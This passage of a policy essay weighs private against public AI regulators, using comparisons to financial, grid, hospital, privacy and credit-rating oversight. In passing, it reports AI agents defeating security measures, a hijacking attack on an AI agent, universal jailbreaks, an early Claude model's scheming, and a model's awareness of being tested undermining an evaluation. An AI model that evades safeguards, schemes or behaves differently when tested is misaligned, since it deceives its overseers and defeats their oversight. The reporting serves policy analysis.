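- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO regularly checking that it works
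- adding loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report

Newsom cited recent cases of AI agents defeating their developers' security measures and breaking into other companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. An auditor who works on site can see models that a company uses only internally, and can ask questions when a problem arises instead of months later. But the auditor would also work every day alongside the people it is supposed to judge. The order does not discuss how to keep the auditor independent.

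Newsom appointed four experts, including Gillian Hadfield, to advise the agency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes a system that resembles her regulatory markets in some ways. The state would set baseline standards for large developers. Licensed IVOs would write test procedures based on the standards, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Audits would be mandatory. The IVOs would regain some of the authority over methods that the 2025 bill gave them, but the state would write the rules they work under.

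The state would keep for itself the power to order a developer to halt a model, which officials could use if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of humans losing control of the model. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations, including cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and allowing the state to limit the use of AI to design AI.

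The report also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. That would be a poor idea while audits remain voluntary, because it would raise their price when the state wants more companies to buy them.

None of these recommendations is binding, and most of the new duties and powers would need legislation. California lawmakers could introduce bills starting December 7. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so Governor-elect Xavier Becerra's administration will have to write the IVO rules and decide how hard to push for the rest.

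## Are private regulators more expert and faster than public agencies?

California's advisers and the supporters of most of the federal proposals assume that private bodies know more about AI than an agency could and can keep up with it better.

Most supporters begin by arguing that private regulators can pay enough to attract experts. Hassabis expects a standards body to need a lot of money, mostly from industry, to attract top researchers and buy computing power for large tests. Google's FARO would pay specialists competitive salaries, according to Tech Policy Press' *Google’s AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*. AI companies hold much of the knowledge a regulator needs, so Thomas would have them lend their researchers to the committees that write audit rules.

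Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, says the government can't compete with industry because of pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules, which make officials sell shares that could bias them. He wants Congress to fix these problems rather than hand the work to a private body. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy argues that AI can change faster than federal agencies can write rules. Like Thomas, he would rather fund a regulator through industry fees than through annual votes in Congress.

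### What the government can pay

In February 2026 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, advertised for technical staff to evaluate frontier models. The ad, reposted as NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), lists a maximum salary of $197,200. That is the usual ceiling for career civil servants, because federal law ties their maximum pay to one level of the pay scale for senior political appointees. *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026), from OPM, the government's personnel office, sets the amount. In NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers nuclear regulators around Dallas, the three highest steps of the top grade all pay $197,200.

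| Position | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| CAISI technical staff, 2026 | $121,785 to $197,200 |
| UK AI Security Institute, top research level, 2025 | £145,000 |
| US "critical position," usual limit | $253,100 |
| US "critical position," with the president's approval | Up to $400,000, for certain investment programs |
| Thomas's benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer | About $1 million |

Thomas's figure is about five times the top of CAISI's range, but it is for total compensation, which at AI companies usually includes stock, while the government figures are mostly salaries. For entry-level AI jobs, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent* compares $145,000 at a mid-tier technology firm with $55,000 in the federal government.

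A 1990 law lets agencies exceed the usual federal pay limits for critical positions, and lets the president approve even higher pay. According to OPM's *Critical Pay, Critical Talent, and Critical Minerals* (2026), no administration had obtained that approval until this year, when President Trump allowed up to $400,000 for as many as 400 posts in investment programs related to national security. These hires can also take leave from a private employer and keep their deferred compensation. The Commerce Department can use the new authority, so it could pay a dealmaker twice as much as the best-paid model tester in the CAISI ad. The law caps such posts at 800 across the government, but the president could ask for some of them to go to AI testers without waiting for Congress.

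CAISI can also skip some of the usual hiring steps. Its parent agency, NIST, citing a "severe shortage of candidates," can hire technical staff directly, without ranking applicants or applying the preference for veterans. The February ad was open for only 20 days. However, new hires may have to serve a one-year trial and then lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them advances the public interest. This might deter engineers who have secure jobs at companies.

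The British government has used an allowance to get around its own pay scale. A 2025 ad for the UK AI Security Institute, copied in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, offers a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 at the top level. Even so, the £145,000 total was worth slightly less than $200,000 at 2025 exchange rates.

A public agency probably can't match company pay for a large permanent staff. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025) calls this "likely impossible" under existing pay ceilings and recommends arrangements for bringing in outside experts during a crisis. One of its reasons also applies to private regulators. People working on the newest models have the most current knowledge, so an engineer who leaves a developer starts to fall behind, even in a well-paid job at an SRO. The paper therefore recommends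 temporary staff from the companies, although depending on them makes a regulator more exposed to capture.

### What public and private testers have found

Higher pay helps only if it leads to better work. Two government bodies, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, test frontier models. Private organizations such as METR, a California nonprofit, and Apollo Research, based in London, also test them, often at the invitation of developers.

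In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought nobody could exploit the flaws. CAISI combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents and built an attack that worked about half the time. The attack could take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

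The British institute looks for "universal jailbreaks," techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, it reported finding them in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get around one model's biological safeguards and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This is useful evidence that safeguards were improving, and it is more convincing than a developer's own claims would have been.

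METR is best known for measuring a model's autonomy by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled human. AI companies now cite this measure. Apollo specializes in testing models for deception. In 2025 it found so much scheming in an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that it advised against releasing that version even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version after working on the problem. In early 2026 Apollo had a few days to test Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output referred to the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's real behavior without substantial further work, and it gave no formal assessment.

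These results don't favor either group. The public testers did original, technically demanding work on salaries far below Thomas's benchmark, and the private ones developed methods that governments lacked. Government bodies also have one kind of expertise that private ones can't buy, because much of what a tester needs to know about nuclear weapons is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency to build a filter for dangerous questions. Hassabis's proposed standards body would also work with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security tests.

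Public and private testers both need a developer's consent to test closed models, unless a law compels access. The Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen and his colleagues describes evaluators seeing models at a company's discretion, under nondisclosure agreements and one release at a time. CAISI did not need permission to test the Chinese company DeepSeek's models in 2025 because anyone could download them. It reported that with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Congress could give either a public or a private body the legal power to compel access to closed models.

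Nguyen and his colleagues add that people who can test models in a scientifically valid way are scarce everywhere, and that no institution has yet done such testing at scale. A well-funded private regulator would therefore start by hiring from METR, Apollo and the government institutes. This might bring experts together in one place, but at first it would do little to increase the number of them.

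Private organizations that write standards have not solved the technical problem either. Hadfield and Clark examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. It requires a company to adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness, and keep records, but lets the company decide what fairness requires and how to measure it. The engineers who write these standards mostly work for companies that will use them, so the lack of specifics probably isn't due to a lack of inside knowledge. Hadfield and Clark partly blame governments, which asked these bodies for risk management procedures instead of technical limits.

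### How long rules take

FINRA can make minor rule changes at once, and Thomas says that larger ones often take "a few months." He compares this mainly with legislatures and courts, which is a weak test of FINRA's speed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2009 that 16 agency rules had taken about four years on average, ranging from one to nearly 14. In 2012 it found that major workplace safety standards had taken an average of more than seven years.

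FINRA is usually faster than that, but its difficult rules take years too. It published a draft of its rule on firms with bad records in May 2019, and the SEC approved it in July 2021. According to FINRA, its proposal on brokers' side jobs was still open for comments in June 2026, more than a year after the first draft. Both were contested and so are not typical. The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists a better example of the fast track, a change to price limits for overnight trading that took effect as soon as FINRA filed it in November 2026.

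For AI, a private body could have an advantage in changes suited to the fast track, such as replacing an outdated benchmark. But a rule that holds back a valuable model would attract as many objections as FINRA's contested rules. The Cato Institute argues that loose government supervision may let a private body use public power without enough accountability, while tight supervision brings back the approvals, appeals and delays. It proposes letting technical standards change continuously and reserving the elaborate procedure for decisions such as blocking a release.

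An agency could use the same division of labor. As Hadfield and Clark explain, the Federal Aviation Administration publishes guidance that accepts a private nonprofit's standard for aircraft software as one way to comply with its regulations. The regulations themselves do not contain detailed software requirements, so the agency can update its guidance without rewriting them.

China's example shows that a government can also produce numerical test requirements quickly. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a government-directed standards committee had issued test requirements. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions for testing what a model generates, at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and at least 500 that it should answer. Hadfield and Clark caution that nobody knows how this has affected the quality or cost of Chinese systems.

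### Twelve years to winterize power plants

NERC's cold weather standards are a good test of the argument for private regulation, because utilities understood the problem best. In early February 2011, severe cold hit Texas and the Southwest. Instruments and pipes froze, gas supplies fell, and about 200 generating units in Texas broke down, ran at reduced power or failed to start. The Texas grid operator ordered rolling blackouts that affected about 3.2 million customers.

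FERC and NERC staff investigated together and published their findings that August. Many plants had failed in the same way during a freeze in 1989. State officials then recommended better winter preparation, but the recommendations were voluntary, and many owners did not follow them or let their precautions lapse. The investigators recommended insulation, heating for exposed equipment, and better maintenance before winter.

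NERC considered a binding standard on winter preparation but published a voluntary guideline instead after the industry objected. FERC could have ordered NERC to write a standard but did not. In January 2018 another cold spell knocked out plants across the South Central states. FERC and NERC called for mandatory requirements in a joint report in 2019, and NERC began work on them.

The standard was still a draft in February 2021, when Winter Storm Uri struck. Freezing was again the largest cause of failure, followed by problems with fuel supply, mostly natural gas. FERC and NERC later found that most of the units that froze did so at temperatures their owners had said they could handle. Texas came within minutes of losing its whole grid, which could have taken weeks to restore. The state officially attributes 246 deaths to the storm, and independent estimates are much higher.

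NERC's board adopted the first binding standards in June 2021 and FERC approved them in August, but they did not take effect until April 2023. In December 2022, before they took effect, a storm forced utilities in the Southeast to cut off some customers. The first standards mainly required owners to have a winter plan, train their staff and share information about their plants' limits. A second set required plants to be able to run in the extreme cold expected at their location. FERC approved it in February 2023 but ordered changes because vague exceptions could have let owners exempt themselves. It approved a revised version in 2024, again ordering improvements, and a third in September 2025.

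Nearly twelve years passed between the 2011 recommendations and the first enforceable standard. The 2011 investigators had already identified most of the necessary precautions, so lack of expertise does not explain the delay. The industry had to bear the cost of these precautions, and much of it was unwilling to do so.

Texas's public utility commission did no better before Uri. After the 2011 blackouts, state lawmakers mainly required reports on how plants prepared for winter. After Uri, they ordered the commission to act. The law was signed in June 2021, and in October the commission required plants to prepare by December 1. That first rule was fairly simple, and the commission added temperature requirements in 2022. Still, it had binding rules in about four months, well before NERC's took effect. How quickly each regulator moved depended mostly on whether someone with authority insisted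 that it act.

AI developers might agree quickly on tests they all expect to pass, but they have less reason to hurry a test that would keep one of them from selling its best model.

### Hospitals with a choice of inspector

Hospital accreditation allows a more direct comparison, because private accreditors and state inspectors do the same job. A US hospital must meet federal health and safety requirements to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. It can have the state inspect it for free or pay a federally approved private accreditor to do so. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission, and its inspectors include experienced doctors, nurses and hospital administrators.

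Lam and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2018, compared 3,337 hospitals accredited by private organizations with 1,063 reviewed by state inspectors. They used Medicare records for about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or older admitted for 15 common medical conditions or six kinds of surgery.

| Outcome | Accredited hospitals | State-inspected hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical patients | 10.2% | 10.6% |
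| Deaths within 30 days, surgical patients | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical patients | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical patients | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating of their experience, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The difference in deaths among medical patients was not statistically significant by the study's preset threshold. The lower readmission rate among medical patients at accredited hospitals was significant, but so was patients' preference for state-inspected hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

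The study was observational. Accredited hospitals tend to be larger and more urban, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they could measure. Still, if private accreditation worked much better than state inspection, a study of this size should probably have found stronger evidence of it.

The federal government also checks accreditors by sending state inspectors to a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the private inspection. GAO reviewed 500 such visits from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed them at 123, or 78 percent. Some problems may have appeared after the accreditor left, and the Joint Commission has since changed its methods, including a switch to unannounced visits in 2006. The check also counts only problems that state inspectors found, and they may have missed some too.

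Even with those caveats, the Joint Commission's inspectors did poorly. They missed problems at more than three quarters of the deficient hospitals, despite having more clinical experience than most agencies could afford. The Joint Commission saw itself partly as an adviser that helped hospitals improve, which could have made its inspectors less inclined to look for violations. The result may therefore reflect the organization's goals for its inspections more than its staff's expertise.

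### What Congress could give an agency

Few of the advantages that supporters claim require a private body. A legislature can give a public agency higher pay, direct hiring, steady funding, access to confidential records and shorter procedures. Thomas concedes this in theory but replies that in practice Congress neither lets civil servants earn $1 million nor exempts chosen agencies from the law on rulemaking.

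He is right about the $1 million but too sweeping about the rest, since Congress has granted public agencies most of these features separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets salaries outside the general pay scale. Congress also exempted the Commerce Department's export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposed rule and take comments. Developers saw the drawback of that freedom in June 2026, when Commerce used the controls against Anthropic.

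Thomas could answer that no single agency has all of these features, and that assembling them would take enormous political effort. But creating an SRO also takes political effort, and the main bills before Congress in 2026 put public officials in charge. A private body would also face some of the government's handicaps. For example, an SRO could hire more easily if it let examiners keep shares in the companies they examine, but its findings would be less trustworthy.

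Congress is less likely to match private regulators' pay than their other advantages. A private regulator could hire engineers who would turn down $400,000 from the government, without needing a vote on their salaries. CAISI and the British institute pay much less and have already found serious flaws in leading models, but they have not yet had to test every frontier model on a deadline.

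## Liability protection as the reward for certification

Unlike a compulsory regulator such as FINRA, a voluntary one has to persuade developers to join, because certification costs money, takes up engineers' time and lets outsiders see confidential work. It may also uncover problems that the developer then has to fix. When membership of FINRA's predecessor was voluntary, brokers joined largely for the trade discounts. Several voluntary plans for AI instead offer protection from lawsuits, which lawyers call a safe harbor.

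The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward for certification. That could be true for a startup trying to sell to hospitals. A leading developer already has customers but could lose a great deal in court after a serious accident, so it would probably value legal protection more.

### Four strengths of protection

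In California, someone who injures another person through lack of ordinary care generally has to pay for the harm, and the injured person has to prove the carelessness. A law can change this for certified developers in at least four ways, from strongest to weakest:

- Full immunity: the court dismisses the lawsuit, however careless the developer was.
- Affirmative defense: the developer wins, even if it was careless, by proving an extra fact, such as that its model had a certificate.
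- Rebuttable presumption of due care: the court starts by assuming that the developer was careful, and the injured person can overturn the assumption with evidence.
- Compliance as evidence: the jury hears that the developer met a standard and gives this whatever weight it thinks right.

An affirmative defense based on a certificate comes close to immunity, because a defendant can easily prove that it holds one. The strength of a presumption of reasonable care depends on how much evidence it takes to overturn it. If any credible evidence of carelessness is enough, the presumption changes little, since the injured person needed that evidence anyway.

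### SB 813's shrinking reward

The March 2025 version of SB 813 made certification "an affirmative defense to liability" in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The only exception, according to Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), was for "claims of intentional misconduct by the defendant." The defense also covered companies that merely used a certified model. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield" and advised clients to include it in their legal and insurance planning.

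The Judiciary Committee's staff called the bill's liability protection "near total immunity." In their example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The bill's only penalty would fall on the certifier, which could lose its designation. Three civil society groups imagined an armed AI drone accidentally shooting down an airliner. The drone's developer would keep its defense even if the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate, because the defense depended only on whether the certificate was in force at the time.

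McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the defense. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the new clause as "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care." An injured person could overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it was probably a weak presumption. It protected only developers, so the company with the self-driving cars would have had to defend itself without it.

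In January 2026 McNerney deleted the presumption, and for about six months the bill gave certified or audited developers no advantage in court. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a clause on evidence, which remained in the enacted law (*SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026). According to GovBuddy's copy of the text, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action."

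The clause refers to the audit, whatever its result. If an auditor listed problems that Halden, the fictional developer, never fixed, the audit could help the people suing Halden. The clause also gives developers little they did not already have. The Consumer Attorneys of California had argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed meaningful safety standards.

The trade association BSA warned the Senate that the clause gave undefined standards weight in court and could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation," according to the Senate's August 2026 floor analysis. A lawyer could ask a jury why Halden had skipped an audit that its rivals had undergone. Under the law, failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, but the lawyer could still ask that question. If BSA is right, fear of looking careless could lead more developers to undergo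 audits than the clause's small legal benefit would.

Anthropic backed the final bill, so at least one large developer supported the scheme even though it offered little legal reward. That doesn't show the company would hire an auditor, since supporting a law that lets the state recognize auditors is easier.

### What Halden would spend on safety

Suppose a flaw in Halden's new model could cause $1 billion of damage to people outside the company. Halden can take no extra precautions, buy basic care (a standard set of tests), or buy strong care (outside experts who attack the model, and constant monitoring). The numbers in this example are invented.

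| Extra care | Cost to Halden | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| Basic | $5 million | 3% | $30 million | $35 million |
| Strong | $15 million | 1% | $10 million | $25 million |

Expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by the damage. Strong care has the lowest total cost, so suppose a court would consider it reasonable and would make Halden pay damages only if it had done less. Carelessness can be hard to prove, so suppose also that a careless developer loses in court 80 percent of the time. With basic care, Halden expects to pay $5 million for the care plus $24 million in damages, or $29 million in total. Strong care costs only $15 million, so Halden chooses it.

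Now suppose Halden can get a certificate that requires only basic care. The next table shows how its choice depends on the legal protection the certificate provides. It assumes that a careless developer's chance of losing falls to 70 percent if the certificate is only evidence and to 50 percent if it creates a presumption.

| Protection | Chance that a careless developer pays | Halden's expected cost, basic care | Halden's expected cost, strong care | Halden's choice |
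|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | $29 million | $15 million | Strong |
| Compliance as evidence | 70% | $26 million | $15 million | Strong |
| Rebuttable presumption | 50% | $20 million | $15 million | Strong |
| Affirmative defense | 0% | $5 million | $15 million | Basic |
| Full immunity | 0% | $5 million | $15 million | Basic |

The affirmative defense saves Halden $10 million but raises the expected harm to other people by $20 million. Milder protection changes Halden's choice only if it lowers a careless developer's chance of losing in court below one in three. At exactly one in three, basic care costs Halden $5 million plus a third of $30 million, or $15 million, the same as strong care. A presumption could therefore weaken safety too if it were hard enough to overcome.

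A stricter certification standard can offset the increase in expected harm from liability protection. If the certifier required strong care, Halden would have to pay for it to get the defense, and expected harm would fall back to $10 million.

This works only while the certificate is up to date. Suppose a month later Halden discovers a new flaw that raises the chance of harm from 1 percent to 3 percent and would cost $4 million to fix. Under ordinary law, ignoring the flaw would be careless and cost Halden an expected $24 million in damages, so it would fix it. With the affirmative defense, ignoring the flaw would cost nothing unless the certifier found out. With the presumption, injured people could show that Halden knew about the flaw, and the expected $15 million in damages would still give it enough reason to fix it.

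Protection can also improve safety when lawsuits are already a weak threat. Suppose Halden could pay at most $200 million before going bankrupt. Taking no extra care would cost it only $8 million in expected damages (5 percent of $200 million, times the 80 percent chance of losing). Basic care would cost $9.8 million in total and strong care $15 million, so Halden would take no extra care. But if a certificate for basic care came with an affirmative defense, Halden would pay $5 million to get it, and the expected harm would fall from $50 million to $30 million.

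Halden would refuse a certificate that required strong care, because it would be paying $15 million to avoid $8 million in damages. Unless certification also brings in customers, a developer won't join a voluntary scheme that requires it to spend more than it expects to save in court. Those savings are small compared with the harm from a catastrophe large enough to bankrupt the developer, so legal protection is a particularly weak reward for preventing the worst accidents.

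### Certainty for developers, lost remedies for victims

The example assumed that courts always recognize strong care, but supporters of legal protection doubt this. If courts wrongly found a careful developer careless 20 percent of the time, strong care would cost Halden $17 million instead of $15 million. A certificate that required strong care and protected Halden from those mistakes would be worth $2 million to it, so Halden would join if the fees and trouble came to less than that. This is the best case for protection, because the developer gets certainty without becoming less careful. Injured people would lose only the payments that courts now award them by mistake.

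Fathom, the bill's sponsor, said SB 813 would combine lower legal risk with business incentives, according to the Senate's January 2026 floor analysis. The 2025 bill's findings went further and claimed that reducing the risk of lawsuits encourages investment and promotes "heightened care." The example shows that the claim about care depends on what the certificate requires. Fathom hoped to become a certifier, so it had an interest in making certificates valuable.

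The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* also supported legal protection. It argued that rewarding developers for a documented effort to meet independent standards would give them predictability and spare them frivolous lawsuits. But it warned lawmakers not to decide too early what the rules should be or who should certify that companies had made a good-faith effort. This is a difficulty for a strong legal shield, because the first standards matter more when meeting them decides cases.

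Dean Ball's proposed protection is narrower than SB 813's original defense, since it covers only what a developer's users do with its models. If a criminal used Halden's model in a cyberattack, the certificate would protect Halden from the victims' lawsuits. If the model caused an accident without anyone misusing it, ordinary liability law would still apply. Deciding how much a developer should have done to stop a determined criminal is harder than judging a defective product, so Ball's version protects developers where court decisions are probably least predictable.

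Critics mainly objected that developers would do only what the certificate required. The Judiciary Committee's staff predicted a "check-the-box" approach to safety and said that companies using certified models would have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could accuse them of causing harm on purpose. In their view, SB 813 set a ceiling for developers, whereas SB 1047, the safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set a minimum.

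They also expected certifiers that compete for clients to lower their standards. If two certificates gave Halden the same defense, it would pick the one that required $5 million of care over the one that required $15 million. The minimum requirements in the April 2025 amendments could have limited how far standards fell.

The civil society groups preferred to drop the liability protection and require AI developers to accept regulation, as makers of other dangerous products must. A legislature that can pass such a law does not need to reward developers for cooperating. SB 813's supporters could reply that California lawmakers had repeatedly failed to pass even an audit requirement.

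### Children's privacy

Congress offered companies a safe harbor of this kind in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). The law requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's permission before collecting most personal information from them. An industry group can write its own guidelines and ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, to approve them. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the FTC's COPPA rule. If a company breaks the guidelines, it usually faces discipline from the industry group instead of an FTC investigation.

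COPPA's reward protects companies from FTC enforcement, while SB 813's original defense would have protected them from lawsuits by injured people. COPPA itself does not let families sue. It also gives programs less room to lower standards than SB 813 gave certifiers, because the programs' guidelines must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule. Programs must also check each member at least once a year.

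The weak point has been checking compliance. TRUSTe, one of the first approved programs, also sold general privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. In 2014 the FTC alleged that in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013, TRUSTe had skipped the yearly reviews it promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that its scans for tracking software had missed most or all of the children's pages on some clients' websites. The FTC did not withdraw its approval after either settlement.

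The FTC was firmer with another program, run by the company Aristotle. In early 2021 FTC staff warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members properly. Aristotle withdrew, and that August the FTC removed it from the list of approved programs, so its members could no longer claim the safe harbor. Removing a program is easier when its members can move to another one, as Aristotle's could.

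Outsiders had trouble finding out who belonged to a program. In 2020 the FTC said that the game company Miniclip had kept claiming membership in one for about four years after the program ended its participation. The FTC changed its rules in 2025 to require programs to publish lists of the websites and services they have approved, and to name their members and describe each disciplinary action in their annual reports to the FTC. These changes address secrecy, but the FTC still has to read the reports and act on them.

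In 2018 Irwin Reyes and colleagues analyzed 5,855 popular free Android apps for children and found that most potentially violated COPPA, mainly because of tracking code that outside companies wrote. Potential violations were also common among the 237 apps they identified as having safe harbor certification. Their software detected what data the apps sent out, which does not always prove a legal violation, but the results still suggest that the yearly reviews were not careful.

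The economist Benjamin Edelman studied TRUSTe's general privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). He checked certified and uncertified sites against a database of sites that security testers had linked to problems such as spam and malicious software. Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained among complex commercial sites. Edelman concluded that dubious sites were especially keen to get a seal and that TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out. Sites certified by a stricter competitor, BBBOnline, were somewhat safer than average.

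Spam is a crude measure of how a company treats private data, and the seals Edelman studied offered reassurance to visitors, not legal protection to companies. But legal protection could attract the wrong applicants even more strongly, because it is worth the most to the developers that expect the most lawsuits.

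## Credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis

Misleading credit ratings helped cause a worldwide recession, while a misleading privacy seal could harm the visitors to one website. The SEC had officially recognized the companies that issued the ratings.

A credit rating is a private company's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Governments and companies borrow by selling bonds, and investors use ratings to compare thousands of bonds that they have no time to study. Ratings run from AAA, for the safest bonds, down to C or D. Bonds rated BBB or higher are called "investment grade," and lower ones "junk." According to a release from the Senate Homeland Security Committee, AAA investments have historically had an expected loss of less than 0.05 percent, and BBB investments less than 1 percent. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, issue most ratings.

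### How an opinion became a legal requirement

Federal regulators used credit ratings for decades before they specified which agencies' ratings they would accept. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds classed as speculative in rating manuals. In 1975 the SEC changed its rule on how much capital stockbrokers must keep. When calculating their capital, brokers had to deduct part of the value of their bonds to allow for risk, and the new rule let them deduct less for highly rated bonds. To prevent brokers from relying on a firm that would rate any bond AAA, the SEC accepted only ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization," or NRSRO. Its staff soon recognized Moody's, S&P and Fitch.

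The SEC went three decades without defining "nationally recognized statistical rating organization." An agency that wanted recognition asked the SEC's staff for a letter saying they would not object if brokers used its ratings. The staff mainly considered whether large investors already trusted the agency, which was hard for a newcomer to show while its ratings had no legal use. By 2000 the SEC had recognized only four agencies beyond the original three, and mergers had brought the total back to three. The SEC proposed formal criteria in 1997 but never adopted them. Recognition did not expire, and the SEC did not regularly inspect recognized agencies.

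Meanwhile, other rules came to depend on the same ratings. Money market funds had to hold mostly top-rated debt, and pension funds could buy some kinds of bonds only if the bonds had high ratings. From 2002, an American bank generally needed $4 of capital for every $100 of home loans it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of mortgage bonds rated AAA or AA. A bank could sell its loans, buy AAA bonds backed by similar loans, and cut its capital requirement by more than half.

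The agencies originally sold their ratings to investors by subscription, but in 1970 they began charging the issuer, the party selling the bond, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites the observation that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy for subscribers to share ratings with people who had not paid. The switch came before the SEC began recognizing agencies in 1975, so recognition did not cause it. But from then on, issuers were paying for ratings that many of their buyers needed by law.

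### How an agency rated a mortgage bond

A mortgage-backed security is a bond that pays investors out of the monthly payments on a pool of home loans, usually thousands. The bank assembling the pool sent the rating agency a file with details of each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan compared with the price of the house. An analyst put the data into a model that estimated how many borrowers would default and how much the lender would lose.

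The bank divided the pool into tranches, which are bonds that take losses in a fixed order. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses nothing until the tranches beneath it are wiped out. The analyst used the model to work out how large those lower tranches had to be for the top one to qualify for AAA. The bank wanted them small so that it could sell more of the pool as AAA bonds, which were the easiest to sell and paid the lowest interest. It could replace some of the loans, add insurance, or dispute the analyst's assumptions until a committee at the agency voted on the rating.

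The bank could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. An agency that lost the deal lost most or all of its fee, which could reach $750,000 for a complicated deal. Becker and Milbourn explain that this kind of shopping was much less useful for ordinary corporate bonds because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every one sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid. The agencies could rate a public company from its published accounts, but a bank selling mortgage bonds could prevent an unwanted rating by withholding the loan data.

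### How BBB bonds became AAA bonds

Banks found the middle tranches hard to sell, so they combined those from many pools into a new pool, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. Most of a CDO could get an AAA rating. Whether the rating made sense depended on correlation, the tendency of loans to default at the same time.

Suppose a bank pools 100 loans of $100,000 each. Every borrower has a 10 percent chance of defaulting, and each default costs $50,000 after the house is sold. The bank divides the $10 million pool into three bonds. The bottom bond of $800,000 takes the losses from the first 16 defaults, and the middle bond of $200,000 takes the losses from the next four. The top bond of $9 million loses money only if there are more than 20 defaults.

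If the borrowers default independently, about 10 will default, and the chance of more than 20 defaulting is only 0.08 percent. The top bond is then easily safe enough for an AAA rating. The middle bond has an expected loss of 0.9 percent, which fits a BBB rating.

But a fall in house prices hurts all the borrowers at once. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of a housing slump in which 37 percent of borrowers default, and that otherwise 7 percent do. Each borrower's overall chance of defaulting is still 10 percent, so an analyst looking at one loan at a time would see no difference. In the slump, about 37 loans default, which wipes out the two lower bonds and causes a loss of about $850,000 on the top bond.

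Suppose a bank buys the middle bonds from 100 such pools around the country and makes a CDO out of them. The bottom 20 percent of the CDO takes the first losses, and the bank sells the other 80 percent as the top bond. If losses in each pool are unrelated to losses in the others, only about two of the 100 middle bonds will take any loss, and the top bond looks almost perfectly safe. In a nationwide slump, all 100 middle bonds fail and the top bond loses everything.

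| Bond | Expected loss, independent defaults | Expected loss, one-in-ten chance of a shared slump |
|---|---|---|
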